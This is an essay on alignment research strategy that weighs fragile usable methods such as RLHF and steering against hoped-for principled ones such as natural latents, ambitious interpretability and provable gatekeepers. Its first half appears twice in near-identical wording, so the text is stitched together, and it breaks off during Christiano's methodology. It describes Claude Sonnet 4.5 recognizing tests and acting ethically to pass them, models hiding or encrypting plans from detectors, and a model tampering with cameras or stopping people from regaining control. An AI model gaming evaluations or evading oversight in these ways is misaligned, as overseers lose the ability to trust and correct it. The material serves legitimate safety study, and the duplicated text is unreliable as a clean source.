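# Should alignment research favour robust methods that do not exist yet over fragile methods that work now?

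## The choice and the three quantities behind it

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, and to keep them doing so as they become more capable. It has several aims, which sometimes conflict. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three: systems should reliably carry out the tasks people give them, their use should not feed harmful trends in society, and very capable future systems should not work towards ends that people would reject. They call the third aim takeover avoidance. Arguments about which alignment research deserves the most effort are mostly about takeover avoidance, but the evidence comes mostly from existing models and the tasks they perform now. Much of the disagreement is about how far success with these models will carry over to very capable future systems.

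An alignment method is a technique for bringing a system's behaviour closer to one of these aims, or for finding out how far short it falls. AI companies already apply several methods to the models they release, but many researchers expect some of these to stop working on much more capable systems. Other methods might hold up better because they would rest on an understanding of why they work, but so far they are only research programmes and partial results. Money and trained people are scarce, so funders and researchers have to choose how much to invest in each kind.

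A *usable* method can be applied to today's models and improves their behaviour, whether or not it would work on much more capable ones. A *principled* method is a hoped-for technique, based on an understanding of why it works, that nobody yet has in usable form. A method is *robust* if it still works when the model is more capable, meets new situations, or optimizes against the method, meaning that training or the model's own planning pushes it to get round the method. A method is *fragile* if it works under present conditions but there is no good reason to expect it to keep working when they change. A fragile method may still turn out to last.

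### Methods that work today

Every leading AI company uses, or has used, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as the foundational technique of the current era in alignment. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) divides the procedure into two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the second, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. RLHF is attractive because raters only have to recognize a helpful answer, so nobody has to write down what "helpful" means.

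RLHF improves models enough that ordinary users notice the difference, but its effects can be removed rather easily. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a little further training or the deletion of selected neurons can remove the safety behaviour. A deeper worry is that raters' preferences cannot distinguish a model that gives a good answer because it has the aims its developers wanted from one that gives the same answer because good answers get it through training. The second case is called deceptive alignment. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that neither RLHF nor red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, is robust against it.

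Developers therefore audit models before release as well as training them. In an automated audit, other AI models play the users, put the model through many invented situations and grade what it does. This goes wrong if the model can tell an invented situation from a real one. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Anthropic met this problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognizing tests and picked the most ethical action in order to pass them.

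Anthropic's researchers worked around this with a third usable method, steering. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other, which gives a direction that roughly represents the difference. Adding or subtracting that direction, called a "steering vector", while the model runs shifts its behaviour. When they subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in roughly 8% of cases. This only partly suppressed the awareness, so the 8% is better evidence that the 0% was wrong than it is of the true rate.

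The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate tool for finding meaningful directions in activations, did no better, despite the large effort the field had spent on them. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, and Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding can be enough. Partial understanding can also cause problems, because without a theory of why a vector works, nobody can predict where it will stop working. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) cites later work which found that steering does not always carry over to new cases and can weaken some of the model's abilities.

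A great advantage of usable methods is that people can measure them with *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal with future models. In one such task, researchers used extra training to give a model a hidden goal, and teams who did not know the goal tried to find it. But a proxy can mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write out "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark made of such cases but miss the lies that matter.

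### Methods that nobody has yet

One hope on the principled side is a theory of abstraction, which would predict which concepts different minds will share. Such a theory matters because telling an AI system to protect a person's health, for example, works only if the system's internal picture of the world contains something that matches what people mean by health. That match isn't logically guaranteed, since two models can make exactly the same predictions and have entirely different internal structure.

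Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a match is certain. Take two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the pair with a latent, a variable that appears in the agent's model and that nobody observes directly. Alice wants to be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows his can work out hers, whatever latent Bob happens to use. Wentworth and Lorell require of both agents' latents that they account for everything the two observations have in common:

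P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

This is the mediation condition. They then prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent also meets a redundancy condition, which is that either observation alone suffices to determine it:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty left about Λ once somebody knows the observation. A latent that meets both conditions is "natural".

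Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about a distant one. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph also meets the redundancy condition, since any small patch of the bicycle's frame reveals it. The proof is short. Both observations contain information about Λ, and Bob's latent has to carry everything they share, so it carries Λ. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and Alice's guarantee covers those choices only if each observation alone determines Λ. The result matters because it survives small violations of the conditions.

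The natural latents theorem is still far from an alignment method. Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem does not establish whether the concepts people care most about are natural latents. It also provides no procedure for finding one inside a trained network, let alone for training a system to act on it.

A second principled route is to understand the networks themselves. *Ambitious interpretability* aims at a full mechanistic understanding of neural networks, while *pragmatic interpretability* uses partial understanding of a model's internals to solve specific safety problems now, as in the steering of Sonnet 4.5. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing for full understanding by replacing the real activations in part of a network with those a researcher's explanation predicts, then checking whether the network performs as well as before.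 Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics of this kind that Gao and others can devise, so researchers use weaker ones.

Very small networks show most clearly how far researchers are from understanding neural networks. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each, compared with billions in large language models. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers. Substantial effort has failed to explain a network with 432 parameters that does the same for ten numbers.

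The third route would rely on proof about what a model may do instead of on understanding the model. In early 2024 the *Safeguarded AI* programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to show that frontier AI could be economically useful under mathematical safety guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers", checkers that let an action through if it provably meets a specification. ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme meant to build the general-purpose workflow for this, for which it had planned an £18 million award. In May 2026 the programme turned to a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance and to cybersecurity, a change ARIA attributes to the rapid advance of frontier AI. This route, too, has therefore produced no method that a developer could apply to a frontier model, though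 one funder's change of plan is little evidence that such guarantees are out of reach.

If you know why an alignment method works, you have a better idea of which changes would break it, and may at least get a warning. Gao compares using methods without that understanding to repairing software by toggling configuration options until the fault goes away, with no idea when the fix will break. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but a theorem holds only where its assumptions do, and an understanding of one kind of network may not carry over when developers move to another. Principled methods still have to be shown to be robust, and the probability that they are is part of the bet.

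How robust a method needs to be also depends on what it is for. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) separates two standards. The strict standard requires a method to keep working however intelligent the system becomes. The looser one requires it only to align a system capable enough to reduce the remaining danger, for instance by doing alignment research itself. A usable method might meet the looser standard even if it has no hope of meeting the strict one.

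### How hard the problem might be

Whether fragile methods will be enough depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. In 2023, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to express this uncertainty that many people have since adopted. His scale of difficulty runs from trivial to impossible. Between them are building a steam engine, the Apollo programme that put people on the Moon, and settling P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which had then been open for half a century. People can express their view of alignment by spreading probability across the scale.

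Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) uses the scale to explain why the good behaviour of current models does not settle how hard alignment is. Hubinger, an alignment team lead at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. If all that remains is to train away faults that people can easily detect, he writes, we are in the steam-engine world, and he expects developers to cope. But every case so far has been an easy one. When a model fakes good behaviour today, it tends to write out its reasons where researchers can read them, and a human can look at a transcript and decide whether something is wrong. Once systems do things too complicated for a human to judge, researchers lose that check and can no longer try a fix and see whether it worked. Hubinger concludes that the evidence has not ruled out Apollo-scale difficulty. He is somewhat sceptical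 that the problem is as hard as P versus NP, but allows that it could be close.

Even the easy end of the scale has critics. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) points out that Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did not build a steam vehicle until 1769, and it had no brakes and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Inventors could learn from their failures with steam engines, but the first serious mistake with a superintelligent system might leave no chance to correct it. Some readers replied that Olah's marks stand for the total effort a problem takes, so a problem that allows no second tries belongs further along the scale. I think the replies read Olah correctly, but the exchange shows that the scale mixes up the amount of work with the kind of work.

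## The choice and the three quantities behind it

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, and to keep them doing so as they become more capable. It has several aims, which sometimes conflict. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three: systems should reliably carry out the tasks people give them; their use should not feed harmful trends in society; and, in what the paper calls takeover avoidance, very capable future systems should not work towards ends that people would reject. Arguments about which alignment research deserves the most effort are mostly about takeover avoidance. But the evidence comes mostly from current models on current tasks, and much of the disagreement is about how far success there will carry over to more capable systems.

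An alignment method is a technique for bringing a system's behaviour closer to one of these aims, or for finding out how far short it falls. AI companies already apply several methods to the models they release, but many researchers expect some of these to stop working on much more capable systems. Other methods might hold up better because they would rest on an understanding of why they work, but so far they are only research programmes and partial results. Money and trained people are scarce, so anyone who funds or does alignment research has to choose how much to devote to each kind of method.

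A *usable* method is one that people can apply to today's models to improve their behaviour, whether or not it would work on much more capable ones. A *principled* method is one that would rest on an understanding of why it works, but that nobody yet has in usable form. A method is *robust* if it still works when the model becomes more capable, meets new situations, or optimizes against the method, meaning that training or the model's own planning pushes towards getting round it. A method is *fragile* if it works under present conditions but there is no good reason to expect it to keep working when they change, although it may turn out to do so.

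### Methods that work today

All the leading AI companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the foundational technique of the current era in alignment. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Then developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. RLHF is attractive because raters only have to recognize a helpful answer, so nobody has to write down what "helpful" means.

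According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a little further training or the deletion of selected neurons can remove the safety behaviour that RLHF produces. A deeper worry is that raters cannot distinguish a model that gives a good answer because it has the aims its developers wanted from one that gives the same answer because good answers get it through training. Researchers call the second case deceptive alignment. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that neither RLHF nor red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, is robust against it.

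Developers therefore audit models before release as well as training them. In an automated audit, other AI models play the users, put the model through many invented situations and grade what it does. This goes wrong if the model can tell an invented situation from a real one. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Anthropic met this problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests and picked the most ethical action to pass them.

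Anthropic's researchers got round this with another usable method, steering. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. The result is a "steering vector" that roughly represents the difference, and adding or subtracting it while the model runs shifts the model's behaviour. When the researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. This only partly suppressed the awareness, so the 8% is better evidence that the 0% was wrong than it is of the true rate.

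The best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, a far more complex tool for finding meaningful directions in activations, did no better, despite the large effort the field had spent on them. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding can be enough. But *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reviews research finding that steering vectors do not always carry over to new cases and can weaken some of a model's abilities. Without a theory of why a vector works, nobody can predict where it will stop working.

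A major advantage of usable methods is that researchers can measure them. They use *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal with future models. In one such task, researchers gave a model a hidden goal through extra training, and teams who did not know the goal tried to find it. A proxy can mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases but miss real strategic deception.

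### Methods that nobody has yet

One hope on the principled side is a theory of abstraction, which would predict which concepts different minds will share. This matters because telling an AI system to protect something, such as a person's health, works only if the system's internal picture of the world contains something that matches what people mean by it. Such a match is not logically guaranteed, because two models can make exactly the same predictions and have entirely different internal structures.

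Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a match is certain. Take two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the pair with a latent, a variable that appears in the agent's model and that nobody observes directly. Alice wants to be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows his can work out hers, whatever latent Bob happens to use. Wentworth and Lorell require of both agents' latents that they account for everything the two observations have in common:

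P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

This is the mediation condition. They then prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent also meets a redundancy condition, which is that either observation alone suffices to determine it:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty left about Λ once somebody knows the observation. A latent that meets both conditions is "natural".

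Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can find the temperature from any chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives you no further information about a distant one. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph also meets the redundancy condition, since any small patch of the bicycle shows it. The proof is short. Both observations contain the information about Λ, and Bob's latent has to carry everything they share, so it carries Λ. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's guarantee holds only if each observation fixes Λ by itself. The result still holds under small violations of the conditions, which matters because real concepts rarely meet them exactly.

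The theorem about natural latents is still far from being an alignment method. Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem does not establish whether the concepts people care most about are natural latents. It also does not provide a procedure for training a system to act on a natural latent.

Other researchers start from the networks themselves. *Ambitious interpretability* aims for a full mechanistic understanding of neural networks, whereas *pragmatic interpretability* uses partial understanding of a model's internals to solve specific safety problems now (the steering of Sonnet 4.5 is a typical example). Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes a demanding kind of test for the ambitious approach. Researchers replace a network's real activations with what their explanation of some feature of the network predicts, then check whether the network performs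 as well as before. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics that Gao and others in the field can devise, so they use weaker ones.

Work on very small networks shows most clearly how far researchers are from understanding large language models, which have billions of parameters. *AlgZoo*, published in 2026 by the research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers. A substantial effort to understand a 432-parameter network that does the same for ten numbers has failed.

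Mathematical guarantees would rely on proof about what a model may do instead of on understanding the model. Through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could be economically useful under such guarantees. It also wanted to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers", checkers that let an action through if it provably meets a specification. ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for this, which had a planned award of £18 million. In May 2026 the programme turned to a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance and to cybersecurity, which ARIA says was because frontier AI had advanced rapidly. The change removes one planned attempt to build guarantees for frontier models, though one funder's decision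 is little evidence that they are out of reach.

Principled methods might be more robust because knowing why a method works gives you a better idea of which changes would break it, and you may at least get a warning. Gao compares the alternative to repairing software by toggling configuration options until the fault goes away. The fix works, but you don't know when it will break. This argument seems right, but a theorem holds only where its assumptions do, and an understanding of one kind of network may not apply when developers move to another. The bet on principled methods therefore has to account for uncertainty about their robustness.

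The choice also depends on how robust a method needs to be. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) separates two standards. Under the strict one, a method must keep working however intelligent the system becomes. Under the looser one, it only has to align a system capable enough to reduce the remaining danger, for instance by doing alignment research. A usable method might meet the looser standard even if it has no hope of meeting the strict one.

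### How hard the problem might be

Whether fragile methods will be enough depends on how hard alignment is, and nobody knows. In 2023 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, described this uncertainty with a scale that others have since adopted. It runs from very easy to impossible, and the points between include building a steam engine, the Apollo programme, and settling P versus NP, a computer science question that had then been open for half a century. A person's view of how hard alignment is can be expressed as a probability distribution over this scale.

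Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) uses the scale to explain why the good behaviour of current models doesn't settle how hard alignment is. Hubinger, an alignment team lead at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. If the only remaining work is to train away faults that people can easily detect, he writes, we are in the steam-engine world, and he expects developers to cope. But he thinks the cases so far have been easy because humans can still check them. When a model fakes good behaviour today, it writes out its reasons where researchers can read them, and a human can judge from a transcript whether something is wrong. He argues that once systems do things too complicated for humans to judge, researchers will lose this check and will no longer be able to try a fix and see whether it worked. Hubinger concludes that the evidence has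 not ruled out Apollo-scale difficulty. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he allows that it could be close.

Even the easy end of the scale has been criticised. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* points out that Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did not build a steam vehicle until 1769. It had no brakes, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Inventors improved steam engines by learning from failures, but the first serious mistake with a superintelligent system might leave no chance to correct it. One reader replied that Olah's marks represent the total effort a problem takes, whatever form that effort has. That is probably what Olah meant, but the exchange shows how easy the scale makes it to confuse the amount of work with the kind of work.

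For someone choosing between research programmes, the kind matters more. Here, the *middle world* is the one where the outcome depends on how good usable methods become, and the *hard world* is the one where only a principled method would do. Martin's ten levels of difficulty help to place them, because they are sorted by the technique that would suffice. RLHF is enough at level 2, and RLHF with added feedback from AI models is enough at level 3. Levels 4 to 6 require better oversight with AI assistance and, at level 6, tools that read models' internals. By level 8, experiments come too late or are too dangerous, and people would need to know in advance how models generalize. Level 9 would mean abandoning deep learning, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. Levels 4 to 6 are roughly the middle world, and levels 8 and 9 the hard one. Level 7, where researchers learn by experimenting on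 dangerous systems that they can still contain, could fall on either side.

Olah's marks correspond only loosely to these worlds. For the hard parts of alignment, Hubinger recommends work including interpretability, ways for people to oversee systems smarter than themselves, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. Researchers can do much of this work on today's models, so one can believe in Apollo-scale difficulty and still expect the outcome to depend on improving usable methods.

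Neither kind of research changes much at the two ends of the line. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes optimistic scenarios, in which existing techniques are largely sufficient, and pessimistic ones, in which the problem is essentially unsolvable and research can only supply evidence for not building very powerful systems. It adds that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until such systems exist. The behaviour of present models alone is therefore not enough to estimate how likely each scenario is.

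### The bet in numbers

We can compare robust methods that do not exist yet with fragile methods that work now by estimating how much a fixed amount of effort, such as one research group's budget for a few years, would raise the chance of a good outcome if it all went to one or the other.

value of usable work = q_M × u

value of principled work = q_H × D × F × r

The numbers in the table are inventions. Nobody has measured any of them, and they serve only to show how the terms interact.

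| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q_M | chance of the middle world | 0.4 |
| q_H | chance of the hard world | 0.3 |
| u | gain in the chance of success, in the middle world, from the block of effort | 0.01 |
| D | gain in the chance that the principled line of work would succeed given unlimited time | 0.10 |
| F | chance that it finishes before the deadline, if it would succeed at all | left open |
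| r | chance that the finished method holds and that developers use it | 0.5 |

In the remaining 0.3 of probability, neither kind of work changes the outcome. The *deadline* is the time by which a method must be ready to affect the outcome. This setup includes the three quantities that people argue about: the chance that a principled method is ready by the deadline (D and F together), its robustness (r), and the *marginal value* of work on usable methods (u), which is what one more unit of effort adds. For example, past work on RLHF may have been very valuable while the next group to work on it adds little.

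D is ten times as large as u, but the two measure different things. Raising u directly raises the chance that things go well, while raising D only raises the chance of eventually having a method. That method helps if it arrives in time, works on the systems that matter, and gets used. All of these conditions must hold, so the terms on the principled side multiply.

Usable work comes out at 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, four-tenths of a percentage point on the chance of a good outcome. Principled work comes out at 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.5 × F, or 0.015 × F. The two are equal when

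F = 0.004 / 0.015 ≈ 0.27

On these numbers, the block of effort should go to principled work if F, the chance that a line of work that would eventually succeed finishes in time, is above about one in four. Principled work is worth 0.0075 if F is 0.5, nearly twice as much as usable work, but only 0.0015 if F is 0.1, well under half as much. Halving any one of q_H, D or r, or doubling u, doubles the break-even point to 0.53, so people who disagree about only one term can reach opposite conclusions.

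The formula also gives usable work no value in the hard world, which some would dispute from either direction. Hubinger thinks it is a very good plan to get as far as possible with existing methods and then use the resulting models to work on the hard parts of alignment, in which case usable work would lead to some principled work later. Martin notes that a technique too weak for the problem may hide misbehaviour while speeding up AI progress, which would make the value negative.

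The terms depend on different disputed questions. F depends on how near the deadline is and how much of the research extra people can speed up. What makes a method hold up under pressure affects r. It also affects the split between q_M and q_H, because the longer usable methods last, the less often only a principled one would work. The size of u and D depends on crowding. The example assumes two equally crowded fields, but if few people work on one of them, the next block of effort there probably adds more.

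The formula leaves out the value of learning. It treats funding as a single decision, but a funder can pay for two years of work, look at the results, and then continue, stop or switch. The value of being able to do this is called *option value*, and it can justify a small first investment in a line of work whose expected value under the formula is too low.

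## The case for betting on methods that do not exist yet

In the invented example, a block of effort on usable methods raises the chance of success in the middle world by one percentage point (u = 0.01). Many people who favour principled methods think the true figure is much smaller. In *The Plan* (2021), John Wentworth wrote that he expects nearly all the available gains to come from "becoming less confused" about agency and alignment. If u were 0.001, usable work would be worth 0.0004, and principled work would be worth more whenever F, the chance of finishing in time, was above about 3%. This version of the case can hold even if a principled method is unlikely, as long as further work on usable methods adds very little.

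### Gliders and the moon

Most technology improves by iteration, in which people build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth reasons that if iteration can solve an alignment problem, it will do so by default, so extra effort matters mainly on the problems where iteration fails. Iteration can fail because nobody notices a fault, and if people missed it in the first ten rounds, they will probably miss it in the next ten. It can also fail because the system hides its faults, either deliberately or because human raters rewarded answers in which the faults did not show. AI might also become far more capable so quickly that people get only one attempt, and weaker systems would be a poor guide to the stronger one. Wentworth thinks every existential threat from AI involves some failure of iteration.

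Iteration also needs a measure that tracks the real goal. A company can test many variations of its website and still lose money if it measures the wrong thing. Wentworth accepts that researchers can devise proxy measures of alignment, but he does not expect improvement on them to bring anyone much closer to aligning a very capable system. He compares this to extending a glider's range, where an engineer can make real, measurable progress without getting any nearer to the moon.

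The glider comparison works only if today's models differ from future ones roughly as gliders differ from rockets. If very capable systems are larger versions of today's, with similar faults and remedies, then results on proxy tasks are more relevant to them than the comparison suggests. The possibility of hidden faults is a reason to doubt that similarity, but the comparison only illustrates the doubt and isn't evidence for it.

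Engineers often build a new bridge or circuit correctly at the first attempt, which Wentworth attributes to theory having already narrowed the search. Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations let them test a beam or a component alone and predict how the finished structure or circuit will behave. Wentworth argues that if engineers in 1600 had wanted a mile-high tower as soon as possible, their shortest path would have been to work on materials and the mathematics of loads, and to build the tower only near the end, instead of putting up ever taller buildings. He still wants experiments. Failed attempts to build amplifiers, for example, drove the first decent understanding of semiconductors. But he thinks that for now experiments should mainly improve and check the theory.

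AI is an awkward case for the argument from engineering, because developers have made language models much more capable without much theory of why the networks work. A defender could reply that researchers can see whether a model has got better at a task, whereas a model that games an alignment test looks the same as one that passes it honestly. That seems fair, but the argument then depends on the earlier claim that present proxies are misleading.

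### The bottleneck that most plans share

Even if theory should come first, researchers still have to choose which theory to work on. Wentworth expects that the world will not follow most of the possible plans for alignment, so he looks for "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that block many of them. For example, someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which design would work. But almost any design would have required them to make prototypes quickly and to visualize the fields and charges inside them, so better tools for those jobs were worth developing. A subproblem that blocks many of the plans people have thought of will probably block some that they haven't.

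Wentworth and Lorell chose natural abstraction, the idea that minds of many different designs would arrive at the same summaries of the world because of how the world is. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) returns to the example of a gas to show why these minds would agree. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities multiplies, so an observer soon loses nearly all the detailed information about how the molecules started. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the container remain useful, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to predict the gas from these quantities. The theorem about natural latents is a first attempt to describe such summaries in general.

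Wentworth sees the lack of a theory of abstraction as a bottleneck for interpretability, because researchers who want to read a network have to decide which parts of it represent concepts. They have tried single neurons, directions in activations and components of weight matrices, but many units of each kind seem to mean several unrelated things at once. Wentworth takes this as a sign that researchers have imposed their own way of dividing up the network instead of discovering the right one. With a theory of abstraction, they would ideally know where to look and what the structures they found correspond to in the world.

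A reliable match between people's concepts and an AI system's own would also help developers give the system a goal. They could find a good goal among its concepts and redirect its planning towards that goal, a plan Wentworth considers typical of the routes that end well.

Some developers hope to hand alignment research over to AI systems, but Wentworth thinks the developers' own lack of understanding would still hold them back. He compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. This client would gain much more from understanding the problem better than from hiring a better expert.

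Wentworth would keep to this order of work even if time were short. In 2021 his median guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 10 to 15 years, but he wrote that he would change strategy substantially only when about 18 to 24 months remained. He thinks it would take that long, allowing for delays, to put together a solution from what people understood by then. In 2023 he repeated the figure and added that ideally somebody should always be working on a hurried solution in case time runs out. At the end of 2025 Wentworth and Lorell still planned to work on foundations until very late. If timelines are short, they expect AI to do some of the work, but they think people will need to be able to tell real progress from plausible-looking "slop".

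This advice makes sense only if unfinished theory is useful. Wentworth thinks it is, because even a little more understanding would improve interpretability and help engineers know which failures to look for. The formula in the invented example leaves out this benefit. If a block of principled work, finished or not, also raised the chance of success in the middle world by 0.005, its value would rise by 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002, and the break-even point for F would fall from 0.27 to 0.13. The advice would still be hard to follow, because people may not know that the deadline is 18 months away until it is much closer.

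Some readers of the 2025 update doubted that one theory could do so much. One compared the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for one for a strong economy, since both depend on many separate ideas. Another argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of human minds, so an AI might not form them naturally even if it shared our concept of a tree. If that is right, a theory of abstraction could still help researchers interpret networks, but it would not be enough to locate human values inside them.

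### What behaviour cannot reveal

Ambitious interpretability starts with the networks themselves. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given it up in favour of pragmatic work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives two reasons to pursue it even though less ambitious work produces results sooner.

The first argument is that understanding a model can distinguish between hypotheses that testing its behaviour cannot. Gao compares two ways of finding a fault in software. A programmer can make the program print messages as it runs, but each run reveals only a little, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its state, which often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. Testing a model's behaviour is like printing messages. It is especially weak against scheming, where a model hides its real aims,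 for the same reason that raters cannot detect deceptive alignment.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleading score on Anthropic's alignment tests is a mild example. But a single steering vector was enough to show that the score was misleading, so the case is stronger evidence for looking inside models than for trying to understand everything in them.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* gives a reason to want more than partial tools. Activation oracles use a model's activations to answer questions about what is going on inside it. An oracle might report that the model was reasoning about being evaluated when nothing in the activations represents that. Researchers who judge oracles by their scores on a practical task could miss such false reports, at least until they relied on one that mattered.

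Gao's second reason is that very capable AI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should prefer knowledge that applies beyond current models, such as an understanding of why a method works. Gao adds that researchers already know many pragmatic approaches will break at some point, and "are just hoping that they'll last long enough". On this view q_M shrinks over time, because the middle world lasts only while those approaches keep working.

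Some industry leaders share the hope. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about creating the equivalent of a very accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and doing it before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

### Why signals have a ceiling

A reader of Gao's essay added an argument about what happens to a usable method once developers rely on it. Many such methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimize against it. Suppose researchers find a pattern in a model's activations that appears when the model plans to deceive, and they train the model until the pattern disappears. The model might have stopped planning to deceive, or it might now represent its plans in a way the detector misses. The pattern disappears in both cases, so the training rewards both equally.

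One reader concludes that all methods of this kind may be limited in how useful they can be. Developers can greatly reduce the pressure on a model to hide, for example by leaving the detector's signal out of training and using it only to compare training setups. But each comparison still favours whatever sets off the detector least, including better hiding. Another reader thinks this understates the problem, because in the worst case a model could encrypt its thoughts and leave overseers with nothing they can read.

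Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, makes a similar point about ordinary training in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Developers can train a model on situations where bad behaviour is penalized. But the model may still seek reward and just try harder to avoid the penalty, and Christiano thinks the evidence of the last few years has made this look more likely. For a very capable model, the surest way to avoid penalties might be to stop people from noticing what it was doing, or from regaining control once they noticed.

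The ceiling argument is a good reason not to rely on a single detector, but it is less clear that deeper understanding would avoid the ceiling. Gao's reader claims only that ambitious interpretability may be more robust to hiding. A more certain advantage of ambitious interpretability is that developers who know what went wrong can correct the cause. If developers trained a model against a detailed explanation of its workings, training would put the same pressure on that explanation as on any other signal. Christiano says the most ambitious interpretability research aims at solutions strong enough to train against, and he thinks ARC's approach is more likely to produce them.

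### Keeping only what survives the worst case

Researchers have to be able to recognize a method that strong before there is a dangerous model to try it on. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes one way to do this. He looks for training methods for which researchers "can't tell any plausible story about how they lead to egregious misalignment". By egregious misalignment he means an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. When he thinks of a method, he tries to come up with a story in which it fails, and if he finds one, he rules the method out. The story does not have to be likely, as long as it contradicts nothing he knows about the world. He also rules out methods that would make an AI uncompetitive, because developers would have to give up too much to use them.

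Christiano gives the example of an AI that predicts what its cameras will record if it follows a given plan, and chooses the plan whose predicted video people rate most highly. In his failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that tampers with the cameras to show the raters something appealing but false.

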